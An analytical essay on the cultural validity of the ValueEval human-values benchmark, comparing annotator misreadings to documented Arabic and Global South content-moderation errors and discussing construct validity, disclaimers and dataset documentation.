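All of these harms are predictions, but researchers have already used classifiers trained on the 2022 dataset to describe real communities. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Borenstein, Arora and colleagues applied two classifiers to more than six million posts from nearly 12,000 Reddit communities. The first, trained on the 2022 dataset and ValueNet, detected ten of Schwartz's values. The second, trained on ValueNet alone, judged whether a text is for or against a value.

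Some of their results agree with surveys. Posts in communities for more conservative or religious US states mentioned tradition more often, with correlations of 0.55 for surveyed ideology and 0.63 for surveyed religiosity. Other results are hard to believe. The classifiers rated a community of monarchists as often discussing tradition but having a negative attitude towards it, and rated a community about religion as negative too. Members may have been criticising particular traditions, or the second classifier may have labelled a gloomy tone as opposition. Readers who took the result literally would get a false picture of what monarchists believe.

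Borenstein and colleagues also translated posts from communities for 32 countries into English and compared the values the classifier detected with survey results. The average correlation was −0.03, which is effectively zero. A classifier trained largely on American labels would produce this result if it misread foreign posts, and the researchers had checked its accuracy only on English posts. But they suggest that Reddit users differ from survey participants and that people behave differently online. An earlier study of tweets also found no correlation with surveys, although it counted value-related words instead of using such a classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence of mislabelling, but it is a good reason not to use the classifier's output to rank countries.

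Borenstein and colleagues avoided assigning values to individual users to protect their privacy. In 2023, van der Meer and co-authors did estimate individual users' values, using a similar classifier trained on the same two datasets, to study why people disagree online. Borenstein and colleagues criticise that study for not directly testing how well the classifier detected values in the users' posts.

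Language models now do similar work without training on ValueEval. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which a model such as GPT-4o scores posts for the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory, so users can choose which values to see more of in their feeds. If the model failed to detect kindness in posts by Nigerian writers, users who asked for more kindness would see fewer of those posts.

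Since people often disagree about the values in a post, Epstein and colleagues propose predicting how each user would read it. They collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts, and users agreed with the resulting personalized predictions more than they agreed with each other. These predictions help readers get the feed they asked for, but they don't help a writer whom those readers misunderstand, because a prediction that accurately matches how they read the post will repeat their misunderstanding.

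Researchers also label the values in what language models write. Zhu and colleagues mention one such dataset, FULCRA, from 2023. If developers used such labels to decide which answers a model should give, labelling mistakes could influence its behaviour. For example, they might train a model to avoid advice based on duty to one's parents because annotators had mislabelled that duty as blind obedience.

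### Documented harm in content moderation

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into a war between Israel and Hamas. Many Arabic-speaking users complained that Facebook was deleting their posts, and its parent company, now called Meta, commissioned an outside review. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, the consultancy BSR (2022) concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content relative to the number of users. BSR found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening to them. Meta more often failed to remove rule-breaking posts in Hebrew, mainly because it had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and had recently lost Hebrew-speaking staff.

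One of BSR's explanations would apply equally to value labels. Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. The company trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the classifiers probably repeated the reviewers' mistakes, especially in Palestinian Arabic. When Meta wrongly removed a post, the user's account received a strike, which could make later posts less visible. The strike remained unless the user appealed. BSR presents the dialect problems as possible causes for Meta to investigate, so the harm is better established than this explanation. There were also no data on how many posts in each language really broke the rules.

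The clearest single mistake was a blocked hashtag, and it had little to do with dialect. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after taking it from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and people were using the hashtag to discuss events there. Instagram and Facebook users could no longer find those posts by searching for the hashtag.

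Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 posts by Arab users that Facebook had deleted, mostly about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post against a translated version of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook. In 59.4% of the judgements, they found no violation, and in 71% they personally thought the post should stay up.

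Facebook had temporarily banned 55% of the users from posting or commenting and had completely suspended the accounts of 9%. About two thirds of the users appealed, but only 16 of them, roughly one in 20, succeeded. However, Magdy and colleagues recruited users through one researcher's Facebook page, and 93% of the users considered Facebook highly biased, so the results can't show what share of all deletions was wrong.

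The US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) interviewed moderators for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, a study of how posts in the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia are moderated. Companies assigned them posts from anywhere in the Arab world, and one moderator blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. Researchers who build language tools said that annotators who don't speak these dialects had also introduced errors into the training data for classifiers. Users in the region noticed that Instagram hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but outsiders may associate it with terrorism. A researcher at a social media company thought this could happen when nobody with the relevant knowledge is present during training, but was not certain of the cause. The study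 included only six moderators.

The organisation then compared four languages. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries and found similar mismatches between moderators and posts:

| Language | Users reporting removals or restrictions | Mismatch between moderators and posts |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | Moderators judged English machine translations without knowing the original language |
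| Quechua | 42.2% | A few moderators covered very different varieties, and one company sometimes translated posts into Spanish for review |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | Moderators judged posts from across the Arab world |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | Mostly Kenyans moderated posts, including those from Tanzania |

These percentages don't measure errors, because some removals may have been correct and users may not know why posts were removed. They also can't show how much of the problem comes from unfamiliar dialects. Kiswahili has the lowest figure even though Kenyans often judged Tanzanian posts, and Tamil users also suspected political pressure.

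Interviewees also described harm from missed violations. Tamil users from oppressed castes reported that slurs against them stayed online. Former Quechua moderators said they had left harmful posts up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent and the rules therefore didn't cover them. Outsiders can thus harm the same community both by removing harmless posts and by overlooking attacks on its members.

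Changing who reviews a post may help. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content from their own country, and Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied. But it has only three million users, so the approach may be hard to copy on a larger platform. The consultancy BSR recommended that Meta improve how it sends Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others. Meta was still reporting on this work more than three years later in its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025).

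### How far the comparison with moderation goes

In both value annotation and content moderation, people judge short texts quickly, sometimes in translation and without knowing the writer's culture, and developers then train classifiers on their judgements. Moderators of Maghrebi Arabic content described having between 20 seconds and a minute per video, while ValueEval's annotators had about three seconds per question. The evidence from moderation makes it plausible that classifiers trained on value labels from cultural outsiders would repeat those annotators' misreadings on a large scale.

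Some wrongful or unpopular removals come from the rules that moderators apply. Meta bans praise for organisations on a list that partly follows US law, and BSR notes that such lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas is on the list and also governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break the rule when they discussed politics. A moderator from Gaza who understood every word of a post might still have had to remove it. In the study by Magdy and colleagues, 41% of the posts were about Palestinian armed resistance and its leaders. Some annotators may have disagreed with Facebook about who counts as a terrorist rather than about what a post meant.

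Unlike content moderators, ValueEval's annotators had no rules about what people may say, so knowing more about the speaker's culture could correct a larger share of their mistakes than of moderators' mistakes. Evidence from moderation therefore can't be used to estimate how many value labels are wrong.

Another difference is that a value label affects no one until someone uses it to make a decision. Its effects may then be harder to notice than a deletion. Meta told users when it had made their accounts harder to find through search, but not when it had made their posts less visible. Ranking posts by their values would work much like reducing their visibility. Users whose posts a classifier had mislabelled would have nothing to appeal against, because they would see only that fewer people were responding.

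## Does a stated disclaimer settle what the benchmark may be used to claim?

A disclaimer settles only what a benchmark's creators do not claim. Kiesel and colleagues deny that their texts represent China or India, so it would be unfair to accuse them of claiming otherwise. But they still need evidence for the claims they do make. Their robustness claim, for example, depends on the labels being correct, and the labels could still be wrong even though readers are warned that outsiders may misread foreign texts.

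### How the wording changed

Kiesel and colleagues included the disclaimer three times in their 2022 paper. When they introduced the sources, they said the data was for training and testing classifiers and was not meant to represent cultures. They then called each part a "necessary approximation", and they repeated the disclaimer in the ethics statement. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues copied that statement almost word for word into the first version of their paper in 2023 but reworded it for the final version in 2024.

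| Subject | 2022 paper | First version, 2023 | Final version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | "not representative of their respective culture" | Same wording | "may not fully represent cultural nuances" |
| Value frequencies in each source | No specific warning | Describe only the dataset | No specific warning |
| Better data | Needs a larger community effort | Same wording | Not mentioned |
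| Annotators from different cultures | A requirement for analysing bias | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Western annotators | Might misread foreign texts | Same wording | Might misread foreign texts |

The 2024 wording is weaker because texts that "may not fully represent" a culture's nuances could still represent most of the culture, which the earlier wording ruled out. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues add that the dataset is not a representative sample of all human argumentation, but few readers would have thought it was. Readers are more likely to assume that the Zhihu arguments are typical of China, and the final version no longer contains a clear warning against this.

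The change may just be a result of shortening. The team condensed the whole ethics statement, including the parts about applications and pay, and nothing suggests that they had come to see the texts as more representative. The final 2024 version is even clearer about the risk of annotators misreading texts from other cultures. It links that risk directly to the dataset's own Western annotators, whereas the 2022 version referred to "an annotator from a specific culture".

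The most useful warning appears only in the first version. After describing which values are common in each source, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues write that they can only call these distributions "descriptive of our dataset". This rules out, for example, treating the many appeals to achievement on Zhihu as a finding about China.

### Do the claims fit together?

Most claims in the 2022 paper are compatible with the disclaimer. In the abstract, Kiesel and colleagues describe their arguments as coming from "four geographical cultures", which is a claim about cultural coverage. This claim is accurate if territories count as cultures, but someone who read only the abstract wouldn't know that 95% of the arguments are American.

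They also call their results first evidence that a cross-cultural taxonomy could lead to robust methods, while adding that this needs more data and research. The results don't contradict the disclaimer, but they can't show that the choice of taxonomy made a difference, because the experiment used only one taxonomy. Testing this would require labelling the same arguments with a second list of values, such as the five moral foundations, and comparing how far classifiers' scores drop on unfamiliar sources with each.

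Kiesel and colleagues found that BERT did significantly better than the baseline "across culture" (p < 0.001), but they pooled the results from all four parts of the benchmark, including the US part. The test therefore compares the two classifiers overall and can't show whether BERT works equally well on each part. On the 20 categories in the US part alone, BERT's lead over the baseline was not significant (p = 0.117).

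The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the disclaimer, because Kiesel and colleagues list analyses that "compare different cultures" among the paper's contributions. If no part of the dataset represents its culture, these analyses compare sources rather than cultures. They also suggest using the taxonomy to study how values differ between argument datasets from different cultures. A future dataset might support such a study, but readers could easily try it with this one.

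Kiesel and colleagues say that analysing bias requires annotators from different cultures. If so, nobody can use the existing data to analyse the labels' cultural bias. The team kept the original annotation setup for the 2023 extension, which was reasonable because changing the annotator pool would have made old and new labels harder to compare. But they could have kept that pool and also had a second group label a sample.

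### From a score to a claim about values

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or, in ValueEval's case, the value an argument relies on.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the problem by starting with something easy to measure. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is

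ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. With an unbiased ruler, the errors cancel out and the average approaches h as measurements accumulate. Self-reported heights on dating websites behave differently. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by larger amounts, so even a million reports would give the wrong difference between the sexes. Value labels would have the same defect if annotators misread texts from some cultures more than others.

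Sometimes a measurement is accurate but measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developer defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so COMPAS could predict them well and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes. Similarly, a classifier with a high ValueEval score is good at predicting which values US crowdworkers saw in an argument, but those may not be the values the argument relies on.

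Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in ranking algorithms, summarises. Applied to ValueEval, they give a mixed picture:

| Component | Question | Evidence for ValueEval |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since annotators judge why a speaker might find something good |
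| Content validity | Does it capture all relevant aspects? | The 54 values are broad, but only people in the US were asked about gaps |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Unknown, because there are no labels from insiders to compare |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Scores also depend on the source and on how common each label is |
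| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it should? | The papers report no test, for example of which readers an argument persuades |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support known hypotheses? | Unclear, because most arguments carry labels from both sides of the taxonomy's broadest contrasts |
| Consequential validity | What are the effects of using it? | They depend on the application |

One of those broad contrasts is between personal and social focus. Schwartz's theory is about people's priorities, so an argument can appeal to both sides without refuting the theory or the labels. The theory therefore offers no simple way to check whether the labels are right. The lack of evidence for convergent validity matters most for claims about culture, and only new annotators could provide that evidence.

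*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, explains that validity also depends on context and is a matter of degree. ValueEval's labels may therefore be good enough for testing robustness across sources but not for comparing cultures.

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors criticised researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks, such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of general ability. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Any dataset contains particular items that particular people chose, so a high score doesn't establish general ability. The same criticism applies to the word "cross-cultural", because four sources, or even 40, are a particular selection and cannot stand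 for culture in general. Naming the sources and annotators makes a claim less impressive but easier to check.

### How ValueEval compares with other benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences. They found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27.0% of the benchmarks, at least part of the data was a convenience sample, chosen because it was readily accessible, while 17.1% used random sampling. These counts are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded (average kappa of 0.524).

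The review did not cover ValueEval's 2022 paper because the review included only papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. By the review's criteria, ValueEval does better than many benchmarks in some respects. Kiesel and colleagues define values carefully and use a significance test, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compare results on the old and new test sets, as Bean and colleagues recommend for extended datasets. However, the texts were chosen largely for convenience, and neither team tested whether the labels match insiders' readings. These weaknesses are common, and Bean and colleagues warn that they can lead to poorly supported scientific claims. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also addresses the problem, adapting convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 AI benchmarks.

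### What happens to the caveat in later work

People who use a dataset may never read the ethics statement of the paper that introduced it. Touché's competition page offers the Zhihu, Nahj al-Balagha and New York Times sets for evaluating robustness, but its section on the data omits the caveat that they don't represent cultures. The two-sentence description on the download page, *Touché23-ValueEval* (2023), has no caveat either. The competition page links to the paper, so careful users can find the disclaimer.

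Four later papers by other teams illustrate how researchers have used the data. They are too few to show how common each practice is, especially since two of them share authors.

Homayounirad and colleagues come closest to repeating the caveat. They mention that all the annotators had a Western background and advise anyone using their method in a new setting to retrain it with representative annotators. But they describe the 2022 data as "multi-cultural arguments" without adding that the texts don't represent their cultures. Their explanation for disagreement also assumes that cultures share the principles behind universalism more widely, which four annotators with a Western background can't show.

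Senthilkumar and colleagues warn that the non-US parts are too small. This is a different caveat, because a larger sample from the same websites would make the scores more precise but would not make the texts representative.

Borenstein and colleagues went furthest beyond the original sources by applying a classifier trained partly on the 2022 data to Reddit communities for 32 countries. Yao and colleagues only took some candidate questions from the 2023 dataset, a use that doesn't require the original texts to be representative or the US labels to be right.

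### What better documentation could add

Several standards for documenting datasets cover information that a short disclaimer leaves out. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe the people who wrote and annotated a language dataset, including their age, gender, ethnicity and native language. "Datasheets for Datasets", by Timnit Gebru and co-authors, includes questions for dataset creators about what larger set their sample comes from, whether it represents that set and how they checked. In 2022, Mark Díaz and co-authors proposed CrowdWorkSheets, which focus on how researchers choose, instruct and pay annotators, and on how annotators' backgrounds might affect the labels.

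The ValueEval papers already answer many of these questions by describing the sources, the rewriting, the annotation interface and the recruitment criteria. Detailed questions can also help readers check what the papers report. According to the ethics statement, every annotator earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Kiesel and colleagues report average earnings of $8.12 an hour, but the researchers paid by the task, so the average alone can't confirm that slower workers earned more than the minimum.

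A data statement's section on annotators, however, would contain little beyond their number and location, because the researchers did not record their age, gender, ethnicity or native language. The organisers could have asked for these details when they invited the annotators back for the 2023 extension.

Not collecting personal information protects annotators' privacy, since in a group of 13 an unusual combination of religion and birthplace could identify someone. But the organisers could have made the questions optional and published only totals, such as how many annotators had lived outside the US. These totals would have helped readers judge whether the pool was Western, as described, although they would not have shown which labels were wrong.

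### Are a few foreign texts better than none?

Kiesel and colleagues have a good reason for including the foreign texts, because testing a classifier only on American arguments can't show whether it fails on arguments from elsewhere. If researchers had to wait for a representative sample from every culture, they might never run such a test. A small team can publish the texts it has, state their limits and ask others for more, as the ValueEval organisers did.

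The objection is that a few foreign texts can give a benchmark more authority than it deserves. Without the 250 arguments from Africa, China and India, nobody would have called the 2022 dataset multicultural. Homayounirad and colleagues repeat this label without the disclaimer, though one example can't show how often readers are misled.

The 2023 Touché competition partly avoided this problem because it ranked systems only by their scores on the main test set, which has 83 Indian arguments among its 1,576 and no Chinese or Islamic ones. First place was therefore not evidence that a system was robust across cultures, but teams could also win without doing well on the least familiar texts.

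The defence that a small team can offer only caveats is more convincing for the texts than for the labels. Collecting a representative sample of Chinese arguments would be a large project, but checking the labels of 100 existing ones would not. At the reported average of two minutes and 40 seconds per argument, three people from each territory could have labelled all 250 non-US arguments in about 33 hours of combined work. At $8.12 an hour, this would have cost about $270 before fees.

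Finding suitable annotators might have taken longer than the labelling itself, and they might have needed more time per argument or higher pay. But the students who recommended the three sources were already working with the research groups, and one of them could have labelled the 100 Chinese arguments in an afternoon. That would have given a rough first estimate of how often an insider disagrees with the US labels.
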